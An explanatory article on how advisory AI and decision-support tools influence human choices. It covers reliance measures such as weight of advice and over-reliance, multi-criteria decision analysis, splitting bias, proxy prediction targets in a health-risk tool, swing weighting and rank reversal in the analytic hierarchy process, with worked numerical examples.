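# How advisory AI and decision-support tools influence human choices

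## What it means to advise without deciding

Courts, hospitals, welfare offices and ministries often consult software before making decisions. A judge considering bail may see a score for the defendant's risk of re-arrest. A doctor may see a warning that a patient is getting worse, and a ministry may use a points-based model to compare sites for a new facility. An *advisory system* is a tool that gives a score, ranking or recommendation to a *decision-maker*, the person or body that keeps the formal power to decide. Research on how this advice affects decisions comes mainly from decision analysis, the psychology of advice and the study of how people work with computers.

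Other systems act on their own output. A spam filter moves a message and a bank's fraud software blocks a card before anyone reviews the decision. The same fraud model would be advisory if the bank sent its score to an analyst, who then chose whether to block the card. The distinction therefore depends on how an institution organizes the work around the model, and some governments give it little weight. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the federal rules on automation even to systems that only present an officer with an assessment, recommendation, score or summary during an administrative decision.

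### When approval becomes routine

The line between advising and deciding blurs when the person almost always approves the recommendation. An official who signs 99 of every 100 recommendations formally decides every case, but it is hard to say how many the official really controls. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In this theory, real authority depends on who has the information, and a subordinate in a firm gains more of it when the superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent. The theory concerns people, but an official with four hundred files, each scored by software, is in much the same position as the overloaded superior.

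A high approval rate does not show whether the official or the tool is making the decisions, though. The essay *Rubber stamp errors* points out that a superior who never refuses may be powerless, or may be so powerful that subordinates propose only what the superior would accept. The second explanation is harder to support for software, because a fixed statistical model does not anticipate refusals. It applies only if people watch what officials reject and change the model accordingly. Judging whether approval is more than *nominal review* (approval without the time, information or authority to reach a different decision) therefore requires facts about the office beyond the approval rate.

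### Points, probabilities and prose

Three kinds of advisory system come up again and again: multi-criteria models, predictive scores and language models.

*Multi-criteria decision analysis* (MCDA) is a family of methods that score options on several criteria and combine the scores, usually with weights. The most common version is the additive model, which the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, treats as standard:

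total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

Scores typically run from 0 to 100, and the weights sum to 1. Take three options and two criteria, safety (weighted 0.6) and low cost (weighted 0.4).

| Option | Safety score | Low-cost score | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 100 | 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 100 | 64 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 | 66 |

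The recommended option, C, is best on neither criterion. Option A scores zero for cost but finishes within six points of C, because in an additive model a strong score on one criterion offsets a weak score on another. Zero marks the bottom of the chosen scale, which may simply be the most expensive of the three options, so totals can be compared by their differences but not by their ratios (C is not "10% better" than A). Britain's Government Analysis Function tells analysts to assess cost separately from the weighted criteria. This example includes cost among them only because the trade-off between safety and cost is easy to follow.

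A predictive score estimates from past records how likely an outcome is for a particular person or case. It becomes a recommendation only when somebody adds a rule for acting on it, and people do not seem to have a stable rule of their own. In an online experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked participants for the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and for a yes-or-no answer. The probabilities did not correspond consistently to the yes-or-no answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found that participants did better at the probability task than at the yes-or-no task.

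Language models, the systems behind chatbots, give their advice in prose. The user can ask for reasons, object, or rephrase the question and get a different answer. Often there is no discrete recommendation to accept or reject, which makes the advice's influence harder to measure. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a conversational assistant or a conventional dashboard of charts. Participants with the assistant reported less mental effort and completed the less demanding tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks grew more complex, and neither group was consistently more accurate. Because only one interface used AI, the researchers could not compare acceptance rates. They instead asked participants how willing they would be to rely on the system for later decisions, which may differ from what people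 go on to do.

### Measuring how far advice moves a person

To measure the effect of advice, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it. Researchers usually use the judge-advisor experiment, which psychologists developed to study advice between people. The participant gives a first judgement, receives advice, and then gives a final judgement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces how researchers applied this design to AI advice, with a surge of studies around 2020.

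In each trial in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they made the prediction again and rated their confidence again.

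When the judgement is a number, researchers usually report the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

Someone who first estimates 40, receives advice of 80 and settles on 50 has moved 10 of a possible 40 points, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person kept their original estimate, and 1 means they fully adopted the advice. The weight falls outside that range when someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it, but *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) reports that this is rare, perhaps under 5% of cases. The same paper gives typical averages of 0.2 to 0.3 from an early literature review and 0.39 from a more recent pooled analysis.

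Whether those averages are too low depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the person. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best policy is to split the difference, a weight of 0.5. If the adviser's error variance is a quarter of the person's, the best weight rises to 0.8. An average of 0.39 looks too low by either benchmark, but it would be too high for a sufficiently inaccurate adviser. An average can also fail to describe anyone in the sample. If four people in ten adopt the advice completely and the other six ignore it, the mean weight is 0.4 even though no one moved 40% of the way. Participants in these experiments do often choose one number or the other instead of blending them.

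Asking for a judgement before showing the advice makes an experiment less realistic. In a real office the score is usually on the screen when the file opens, so the decision-maker never records an independent first judgement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, of which 20 asked for a judgement first and 4 showed the advice from the start (some papers ran both designs). Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders directly and saw no clear difference in accuracy. That is somewhat reassuring, but Guo and colleagues found that the best attainable scores differed between the two groups, and they think the comparison should be re-examined.

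All these measures are based on behaviour, and people's opinions of advice can be a poor guide to how they use it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants chatted with a language model or another person before deciding on a donation, while a third group had no adviser. The model shared more facts and justified its recommendations more often, and participants preferred its advice. When advisers suggested an amount, the model and the human advisers suggested almost the same amount on average (£36.70 and £35.90). Final donations did not differ between the groups, including the group that received no advice.

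### Right and wrong advice

*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. To distinguish these from a coincidence of opinion, researchers compare the advice with the judgement the person made before seeing it. The table follows the scheme in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) for a question with two possible answers.

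| First judgement | Advice | If the person keeps the first judgement | If the person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the tool |
| Right | Right | No evidence about reliance | Rare; not a response to the advice given |
| Wrong | Wrong | No evidence about reliance | Rare; not a response to the advice given |

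In the last two rows, the person and the advice agree, so someone who studied the advice closely, someone who ignored it and someone who would have deferred to anything on the screen all give the same answer. The weight of advice cannot be calculated in these cases, because its denominator is zero when the advice equals the first estimate. Agreement may still have effects other than changing the decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people scrutinised an AI's reasoning less once they agreed with its conclusion.

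In an invented example, a caseworker makes 100 yes-or-no judgements, answering each one before and again after seeing a tool's advice. She and the tool agree from the start in 70 cases, both right in 60 and both wrong in 10, and she keeps her answer in all 70. They disagree in the other 30, where the tool is right in 20 and she is right in 10. She switches to the tool's answer in 13 of the 20 cases where it is right and in 4 of the 10 where it is wrong.

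Suppose a person's initial answers match a decision-support tool's in 70 of 100 cases, and she switches to the tool's answer in 17 of the other 30. Her final answers then match the tool's in 87 cases. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) calls the share of final answers that match the agreement fraction, here 87%, and the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches the switch fraction, here 57%. The agreement fraction is higher because it includes the 70 cases in which she would have given the same answer without the tool, so it can make her seem more deferential than she is.

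She gets 79 answers right, compared with 70 on her own and 80 for the tool alone. Of her 21 errors, 14 match wrong advice and 7 come from rejecting right advice, so a simple count suggests that her main problem is relying on the tool too much. But she would have scored one point higher by following it every time. Guo and colleagues describe this contradiction in published experiments, where the team does worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, but its errors suggest too much.

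The measured rate of over-reliance depends partly on whether it includes the ten cases in which the caseworker and the advice were both wrong. What Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view is based only on the advice and the final answer. It counts those ten cases as over-reliance, so the caseworker accepts 14 of 20 pieces of wrong advice (70%). The scheme in the table excludes them, so she accepts 4 of 10 (40%). Ten of the 22 experiments in their review used the traditional view and ten used the newer one, so reported rates of over-reliance are often not comparable.

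Figliè and colleagues note that no acceptance rate is too high or too low in itself, and list three tests that researchers have used. The caseworker fails the test that compares acceptance with the tool's accuracy, because her overall acceptance rate of 87%, which agreement inflates, exceeds the tool's 80% accuracy. She passes the test that compares acceptance of wrong and right advice (70% against 91%). She also passes the strictest test, which looks only at cases where following or refusing the tool made the difference between a right and a wrong answer (40% against 65%).

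Guo and colleagues propose a cleaner standard. They measure reliance only where person and tool disagree, and they call it over-reliance when the person follows the tool more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would. Suppose a perfect reader of the case files could always tell whether the caseworker or the tool was right. That reader would follow the tool in 20 of the 30 disagreements and get 90 answers right. The caseworker followed it in 17, so by this definition she under-relies. If the perfect reader were limited to 17 switches, they would get only 87 right. So of the 11 answers by which she falls short of 90, 3 come from following the tool too rarely and 8 from following it in the wrong cases.

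Automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool against evidence at hand, is only one possible reason for a high acceptance rate. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was consistently better at it than they were, so accepting nearly all its advice would have been close to optimal. Bansal and colleagues used law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People followed the AI too often, but Guo and colleagues calculate that this hurt their performance only slightly and that most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues' main estimate probably overstates that second loss because it assumes a reader who can use all the information in each question, but they report the same conclusions from a more cautious calculation.

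All of this assumes that a correct answer exists. Re-arrest predictions and exam questions have one, at least in principle, but *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* observes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. The three-option example has none either. According to the Government Analysis Function, an MCDA model indicates what a decision-maker should choose to be consistent with preferences already stated, and it rarely captures every nuance. A minister who sees the totals and picks A over C may have contradicted those preferences, or may have noticed something the two criteria left out.

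## Choosing the options, criteria and prediction targets

Before a minister sees total scores of 60, 64 and 66 for options A, B and C, somebody has chosen those three options, picked safety and low cost as the criteria, and defined what scores of 0 and 100 mean. The totals don't show these decisions, and changing any of them can change which option comes first.

### From a problem to a shortlist

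An MCDA begins with the decision context, which covers the question to settle, the people who will settle it and the people it affects. The Government Analysis Function recommends exploring this context in workshops, where participants keep asking "how" and "why" until they reach the ends they care about. The wording of the question limits which options can be considered. If a council asks where to build an incinerator, it rules out a recycling scheme, even one that would have scored well.

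*Generating policy alternatives for decision making* (Hämäläinen, Lahtinen and Virtanen, 2024) points out that research on decision models usually starts from a fixed set of options, whereas a real policy option is often a bundle of measures that somebody has to put together. One plan for managing a watercourse combined a water regulation scheme with more than thirty other measures. In the paper's experiment, participants assembled a climate policy from a menu of measures in a simplified game. One technique was to add measures one at a time, and the other was to start with all of them and take measures away. The technique could change the policy that people ended up with. The researchers ask, but do not answer, whether taking measures away makes people consider the package as a whole, while adding them encourages short-sighted choices.

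Analysts then cut the long list to a shortlist. For British public spending, the Government Analysis Function said in 2024 that government policy allowed MCDA only at the long-list stage. The policy called for cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis of the shortlist, so an option that analysts remove using MCDA doesn't get this fuller analysis.

Setting a minimum score is one way to shorten the list of options. If a ministry rejected every option scoring below 50 for safety, it would reject B, even though B has the highest total when safety and cost count equally. An additive model alone would let B's low cost offset its low safety score, but the minimum prevents this.

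A safer way to shorten the list is to remove any option that another *dominates*, meaning that the other does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. None of the three options dominates another. A fourth option scoring 60 for safety and 50 for low cost would score lower than C on both, so it could be removed before anyone discussed weights. Even this method depends on having the right criteria. In the Government Analysis Function's invented example of a crisis-response centre, one option scores worse than four others on every criterion, but deleting it would be premature because cost is not among the criteria and the option might turn out to be cheap.

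The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for British officials, cites the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who thought it was a mistake to list options before setting objectives. Options matter only for the objectives they achieve, so a team that starts from objectives may think of options nobody had proposed. In public tenders the objectives have to come first, because the buyer fixes the scoring scheme before seeing any bids.

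Objectives should describe ends and leave the means open. For the crisis-response centre, "maximise training capacity" is a suitable objective, which analysts can divide into indoor and outdoor capacity. "Maximise the number of trainers" is unsuitable because hiring trainers is only one way to increase capacity. An option that reached the same capacity with fewer trainers would lose points for no good reason.

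A criterion turns an objective into something analysts can measure or judge. For example, calls handled per hour might measure the performance of the centre's information system. If there is no natural unit, analysts can write a scale that describes each level or use a proxy, such as the distance to a trunk road for the quality of transport links.

Each scale also needs a top and a bottom, which are easy to get wrong. In *Application of a Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique to Evaluation of Nuclear Waste* (1977), Otway and Edwards had ten technical specialists set up criteria for hypothetical disposal sites. The scale for geological disturbance gave a score of 0 to a site certain to have a significant earthquake every year. Otway and Edwards later admitted that nobody would seriously propose such a site. With the bottom that low, plausible sites all score near the top, so the scale does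 little to distinguish them.

### Testing the list of criteria

The Department for Communities and Local Government suggests starting the list of criteria by asking what would distinguish a good choice from a bad one and writing down every answer. A typical list has six to twenty criteria, although a decision on where to put a nuclear-waste facility may have more than a hundred. The team then checks the list before anyone scores an option.

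The first check is whether the list of criteria is complete, because a missing category can decide the result. An American ranking of nuclear-waste repository sites in 1986 changed when cost was left out. A list can also contain redundant criteria. A criterion on which every option performs equally well cannot affect the ranking, but deleting it at this stage is risky because nobody has formally scored the options yet and a later option may perform differently. For example, road access does not separate three sites that all have good roads, but it would matter if someone proposed a fourth site up a mountain track.

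When a list of criteria is long, the minor ones can together cancel out the main one. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, examined 61 environmental and energy applications of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA). In the ten with more than twenty criteria, over two thirds of the criteria had weights of 0.05 or less. In three applications with long lists, the five to eight lightest criteria together weighed as much as the heaviest one. Those weights may reflect what the participants wanted, or they may be a side effect of the list's length.

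Each criterion must also be measurable, at least in the sense that an expert could judge how well an option does on it. "Environmental impact" is usually too vague for this, and the normal remedy is to break it into parts such as noise and water quality. (Breaking criteria up has a side effect on the weights, which the three-option example will show.)

Adding up weighted scores also requires *preferential independence*, which in practice means that people can score each option on one criterion without knowing how it does on the others. Suppose a health authority compares hospital plans on the number of beds and the number of nurses. Extra beds are worth little without nurses to staff them, but they still raise a plan's weighted sum. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to listen for stakeholders who hesitate to give a preference because "it depends" on another criterion. The analysts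 can then merge the two criteria, here into the number of staffed beds, or reject any plan that falls below a minimum on either. If neither works, they need a more complicated formula than a weighted sum.

Double counting is probably the easiest mistake to make in public decisions. Appraisals of transport schemes sometimes list both the number of accidents a scheme would prevent and the money those accidents would have cost. Both figures are useful in a table describing the schemes, but if each goes into the weighted sum with a weight of 0.2, the same accidents carry a weight of 0.4 without anyone having decided that they should.

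Two criteria can be correlated without counting the same thing twice. The Department for Communities and Local Government gives the example of a drug company that rates new compounds on commercial value and on unmet medical need. Serious, widespread diseases offer large markets, so the scores will be correlated. To test whether need is a separate criterion, the company can imagine two compounds with the same cost, expected return and scores on everything else, except that one meets a greater need. If the company is indifferent between them, it values need only for the revenue, and using both criteria would count that revenue twice. If it prefers the compound that meets the greater need, perhaps because its stated mission is to extend life, it should keep need as a separate criterion. Whether the two criteria double count can therefore depend on the company's aims.

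### How splitting a criterion changes its weight

*Splitting bias* is the tendency for a criterion to gain total weight when someone divides it into parts. In the three-option example, suppose an analyst replaces safety with two criteria, safety during construction and safety in operation, and each option keeps its original safety score on both. Because the table weights every criterion equally, the two safety criteria together have twice the weight of any other criterion.

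| Option | Safety and low cost (half each) | Construction safety, operating safety and low cost (a third each) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 66.7 |
| B | 70 | 60 |
| C | 65 | 66.7 |

The options are the same as before, but safety now has two thirds of the weight instead of half. As a result, B falls from first to last, and A and C tie for first. The split would matter even if people corrected for most of it, because C overtakes B once the total weight on safety passes about 57%.

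Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested whether people behave like this. Participants weighted the parts of a value tree, a diagram that divides broad objectives into measurable attributes. Each tree had three objectives, divided into a total of three, four, five or six attributes. Participants gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of a tree under several weighting techniques. The effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from overall judgements instead of asking about each attribute. The researchers attributed the effect to attention, because a concern presented in detail comes to mind more easily.

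Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, later tested whether training could remove the bias in a real decision, the regulation of a lake and river system. They asked local residents and university students to weight differently structured trees. Most of the students avoided the bias, but nearly all of the residents showed it, giving a group of attributes a total weight that grew in proportion to the number of attributes in it. The students' result is less encouraging than it looks, because some of them treated the task as a calculation exercise in which the aim was to keep the bias small, and the residents are more like the people a public body would consult.

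Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that average weights across a large group are a poor guide to individuals. Averages tend towards equal weights, and equal weights produce the pattern in the table whatever any one person was thinking. In the experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), dividing an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it. The objection about averages is weaker for the lake study, where nearly all the residents showed the bias. Splitting bias seems common, especially among people new to the method, but not universal.

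One explanation, from *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, is that people start by giving every attribute the same weight and then adjust too little. People did adjust in the real applications that Marttunen and colleagues studied, where the lowest and highest weights on the main objectives averaged 0.15 and 0.43.

One remedy is to set the weights from the top down. People first split the weight equally between safety and cost, then divide safety's half between construction and operation. This returns the totals to 50, 70 and 65, so B wins again. Most real applications seem to use some version of this method, but Marttunen and colleagues found signs of the opposite error in them. In 71% of 103 sets of weights from uneven trees, the criteria in the smallest branch had a higher average weight than those in the largest.

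They call this *asymmetry bias* and explain it with a tree that has two criteria in one branch and five in the other. If all seven matter equally, the larger branch should get two and a half times the weight of the smaller one. People who weight the branches more evenly than that give each of the five criteria too little weight. Some of the 71% may reflect real preferences, since nobody has an independent measure of the weights these participants wanted. Hämäläinen and Alaja recommend balancing the structure of the problem, which should reduce both errors. Until that is done, whoever drafts the tree can shift weight between concerns, intentionally or not, by choosing how many criteria to divide each one into.

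### What a predictive tool predicts

A predictive tool ranks cases by the predicted value of a target variable, the recorded outcome that its model learns to predict, rather than by weighted criteria. Cases with the highest predicted values go to the top of the list. The target has to exist in the records, so it is often a proxy for what the institution cares about. A court may want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but its data show only whether the police arrested them again.

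Proxies also cause problems in MCDA. Marttunen and colleagues describe an experiment on pollution control in which participants gave too much weight to emissions relative to illness, which was the fundamental concern. But an MCDA names the proxy in its list of criteria, where participants can object to it, whereas the user of a predictive tool may see only a risk score, with no reminder of which outcome it predicts.

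*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented the best-known case, a commercial tool that American health systems were using to find patients with complex needs for a programme of extra care. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the programme. The tool predicted each patient's future medical costs from past insurance claims. It did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about as accurate for Black patients as for white ones.

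The problem came from using cost as the prediction target. Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Ranking patients by cost therefore made Black patients appear healthier than they were. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

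To isolate the effect of the target, Obermeyer's team trained new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and about 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

There were reasons to choose cost. Sick people usually cost more, every claim records a price, and a programme meant purely to save money might reasonably look for expensive patients. Cost was easy to measure, but it was a poor proxy for the objective, which was to reach people who needed care. The number of diagnosed conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. A condition enters the records only when a doctor diagnoses it, so people with poor access to care may look healthier than they are.

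The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same disparity. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. That figure comes from an experimental change to the model and does not measure how many more Black patients entered care programmes afterwards. Soon after publication, New York's insurance and health regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the tool, to show that the tool did not discriminate or to stop using it.

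### Who chooses the criteria

The Department for Communities and Local Government says a public body might represent the views of experts, ministers, senior officials, the general public or the people a decision directly affects. It suggests objectives wide enough to cover the main concerns of people as a whole, but otherwise only tells analysts to deal openly with the question of whose views to represent. By contrast, the Government Analysis Function says the model should include only the preferences of a chosen group, the "decision stakeholders". Everyone else can influence the model only through this group, so choosing its members is one of the most consequential steps in the process. Subject experts should advise on how well the options perform without expressing preferences of their own.

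One argument for leaving criteria to experts is that some are hard to think of without training. The specialists in the exercise by Otway and Edwards proposed two that a panel of residents would be unlikely to suggest: the distance radioactive material would have to travel through rock to reach anything people use, and its speed compared with groundwater. Consultation also takes time and does not guarantee new ideas. Hämäläinen and colleagues mention a large participation exercise in which stakeholders proposed actions that were not very innovative.

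The same exercise is also evidence against relying on experts alone. The experimenter opened the discussion by proposing public attitude towards the site as a criterion, and then distance from a population centre. All the specialists agreed that public attitude was relevant and important. They then added four criteria of their own and, after some prodding, a fifth, all of them physical properties of the site or its location. Because the experimenter spoke first, we can't tell whether the specialists would eventually have raised public attitude themselves. Cost was not on the list, and one of the specialists later invented the sites on the assumption that all of them were within budget.

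Danielson (2009), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Complex Public Decisions*, argues for involving stakeholders from the start in defining the criteria and even suggesting options. He says that early involvement makes people more willing to accept the eventual decision because they can see that the analysis includes their concerns. Acceptance is a benefit, but it does not show that the criteria and options are better. His example of a panel on genetically modified crops comes closer to showing that, since the panel clarified why farmers, consumers and environmentalists favoured different options, without trying to choose the best one.

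Danielson also gives less flattering reasons why officials resist. Experts may not want to share influence, and a politician with a hidden preference for one project may not want explicit criteria that would expose it. But some of the objections he reports are reasonable. Consultation can delay an urgent decision, groups left out of it may call the result illegitimate, and participants are usually unelected.

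Officials can avoid some of the delay by drawing criteria from what interest groups have already published, or by having team members play the part of each group. The Department for Communities and Local Government accepts both methods as alternatives to involving people directly. Both take little effort and may catch an obvious omission, but they leave officials to decide what each group would have said.

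A more promising compromise, described by Marttunen and colleagues, is for experts to handle the technical criteria at the bottom of the tree while stakeholders or the public choose between the broad goals at the top. However, people may respond to a label such as "the environment" without knowing which criteria it covers, so someone has to explain what each goal would mean in practice. Dividing the work this way looks sensible for the health tool. Patients could have told the designers that the extra care should go to the people who needed it most, but researchers needed access to the records to find out that selecting people by predicted cost missed many of them.

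## Scoring, weighting and setting thresholds

Once a team has its options and criteria, it has to score how each option performs and decide how much each criterion counts. Suppose that options A, B and C cost £100 million, £50 million and £70 million. Those prices match the low-cost scores of 0, 100 and 60 in the original example. With weights of 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on cost, C came first with 66 points, ahead of B with 64 and A with 60.

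### From performance to scores

A *value function* converts performance on a criterion into a score. Here, the value function for cost is a straight line, so every £1 million saved adds two points. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) also assumes straight lines for measurable criteria in its "light touch" version of MCDA. It reserves curved functions, which can represent diminishing returns, for fuller analyses.

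Scoring on a linear scale requires the strong assumption that people care equally about equal differences. The Department for Communities and Local Government gives the example of a family comparing toasters that cost between £18 and £30. On the family's linear scale, a £5 difference is worth 42 points anywhere in that range, so going from £20 to £25 must bother them as much as going from £25 to £30. A ministry might not value savings this way when comparing the three options. Choosing C over A saves £30 million, and choosing B saves another £20 million. If the ministry cared less about the first saving than the second, C's cost score might be 45 instead of 60, which would reduce its total to 60 and make B the winner.

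Analysts also choose what the ends of the scale mean. On a relative scale, 0 and 100 are the worst and best options under comparison. On a fixed scale, they are levels set in advance, such as the lowest acceptable and highest feasible performance. Fixed scales suit options that arrive one at a time. In the three-option example, cost is on a relative scale and safety is on a fixed one, since the least safe option scores 40 rather than 0. Analysts can mix the two as long as each weight fits the range of its scale.

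### Swing weights

The weights given to safety and cost should depend on how much safety and how much money are at stake. A slight reduction in risk may be worth less than £50 million and a large one far more, so the general statement that "safety matters more than cost" is not enough to justify giving safety the larger weight.

A *swing weight* measures how much it matters to move from the worst to the best level on a criterion's scale. Participants usually set swing weights in three steps:

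1. They imagine an option at the bottom of every scale and pick the one criterion they would most like to raise to the top. That swing gets 100 points.
2. They compare each remaining swing with the first. A swing worth half as much gets 50 points.
3. The analyst divides each number by the total, so that the weights sum to 1.

If the ministry gives 100 points to the full safety swing and 67 to saving £50 million, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Each safety point then adds 0.6 to an option's total and each £1 million saved adds 0.8, so the weights imply that moving from 0 to 100 on the safety scale is worth £75 million. Someone who finds that figure absurd has a good reason to change the weights.

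Suppose the analyst now puts safety on a relative scale too, with B at 0, C at 50 and A at 100. The safety swing covers only 60 of the old points, which are worth £45 million at the same price. That is less than the £50 million cost swing, so the weights become 0.47 for safety and 0.53 for cost. The totals are 47 for A, 53 for B and 55 for C, the same order as before. Cost now has the larger weight, even though the ministry's values haven't changed.

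This is why the UK government tells analysts never to derive weights from importance alone. Its example is a family buying a car. Safety is very important, but if every model on the list is about equally safe, safety should have a low weight because it hardly helps the family choose.

People seem to find it hard to adjust weights to the range. In experiments published by Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber in 1993, participants changed their weights too little when the ranges changed. Gregory Fischer reported in 1995 that people responded more to the range when they made explicit trade-offs than when they rated importance directly. Swing weighting shows people the range, which should help, but they can still answer as though asked about importance. In the toaster example, the father insists that toasting evenly matters most to him. When his daughter points out that every toaster on the shortlist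 does so, he accepts a low weight but remains uneasy.

A group also has to decide whose weights to use. The Department for Communities and Local Government suggests that participants each write down a weight before any discussion and then show their answers. Those who gave the highest and lowest weights explain their reasons. A smaller group, usually the decision-maker or the most senior people present, then sets the weight, informed by the discussion but not bound by it. If people can't agree, the analyst can run the calculation with several sets of weights, and the same option may score highest each time.

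### How a hopeless option changes the winner

Adding option D, which scores 40 for safety and costs £150 million, changes the other options' cost scores even though nobody should choose D. It is no safer than B and costs three times as much, and A and C are both safer and cheaper. But D becomes the new bottom of the relative cost scale, which doubles the range from £50 million to £100 million.

| Option | Safety score | Cost score without D | Total without D | Cost score with D | Total with old weights | Total with adjusted weights |
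|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 71.4 |
| B | 40 | 100 | 64 | 100 | 64 | 74.3 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 66 | 80 | 74 | 75.7 |
| D | 40 | n/a | n/a | 0 | 24 | 17.1 |

If the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4, A moves from last place to first. This is a *rank reversal*, a change in the order of existing options when another option enters or leaves. The order changes because the weight of 0.4 now covers a swing of £100 million. This doubles the implied price of the whole safety scale to £150 million, which favours the safest option even though nobody decided that safety was worth more.

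The adjusted weights in the last column double cost's weight relative to safety's, to match the doubled range. The ratio of safety to cost goes from 0.6:0.4 to 0.6:0.8, or 0.43 and 0.57 when scaled to sum to 1. Safety is again worth £75 million, and the original order returns.

The Department for Communities and Local Government's simpler remedy is to keep the old scale and let new options score below 0 or above 100. D would score −100 for cost and −16 overall, and nothing else would change. Removing dominated options first would also have worked here, but an expensive option that was best on some third criterion would remain and stretch the cost range just as much.

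### Comparing in pairs: the analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty's widely used *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP) sets weights by having participants compare criteria two at a time. They rate how much more important one criterion is than the other, from 1 (equally important) through 3 (moderately more), 5 (strongly) and 7 (very strongly) to 9 (overwhelmingly). The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal, so a 5 in one direction is 1/5 in the other. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* criteria, or 45 for ten.

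The Department for Communities and Local Government works through an example with three criteria. Each cell in its table gives the importance of the row's criterion relative to the column's.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Criterion 2 | 1/5 | 1 | 3 |
| Criterion 3 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 |

If the answers were perfectly consistent, every cell would equal the ratio of two weights. Multiplying the table, treated as a matrix, by the list of weights would then give the same list multiplied by 3, the number of criteria. The weights would therefore be an *eigenvector* of the matrix, with an *eigenvalue* of 3.

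Real answers are usually inconsistent to some degree. In this example, criterion 1 is rated five times as important as criterion 2, which is rated three times as important as criterion 3. Consistency would require a 15 in the top right-hand cell, but the scale stops at 9. Saaty's method takes the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue, about 3.03 here, and scales it to sum to 1, which gives weights of 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07. Fully consistent answers would give an eigenvalue of 3, so these are only slightly inconsistent.

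Participants in AHP then compare the options in pairs on each criterion. The method converts their answers into shares that sum to 1, multiplies the shares by the weights and adds up the results. People generally find the comparisons easy, and the method collects more of them than it needs, so analysts can check the answers against each other. These are practical advantages over swing weighting, which requires a less familiar kind of judgement. But participants in AHP rate the importance of criteria before anyone has set the measurement scales, so they can't know what ranges they are comparing. Critics also object that no theory connects "strongly more important" with the number 5.

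The most serious dispute is about rank reversal, which Belton and Gear reported in AHP in 1983. Suppose two sites, X and Y, are scored on access and quiet, each weighted 0.5. Y is four times as good as X for access, and X is three times as good as Y for quiet. Then somebody proposes a third site, Z, identical to Y.

| Site | Access share | Quiet share | Total | Access share with Z | Quiet share with Z | Total with Z |
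|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Z | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Adding Z, a copy of the winning site Y, has made the losing site X win. Y used to have most of the share for access but now splits it with Z, while X still has most of the share for quiet. The Department for Communities and Local Government calls this kind of reversal "alarming" and says it happens because the method doesn't relate scores consistently to weights.

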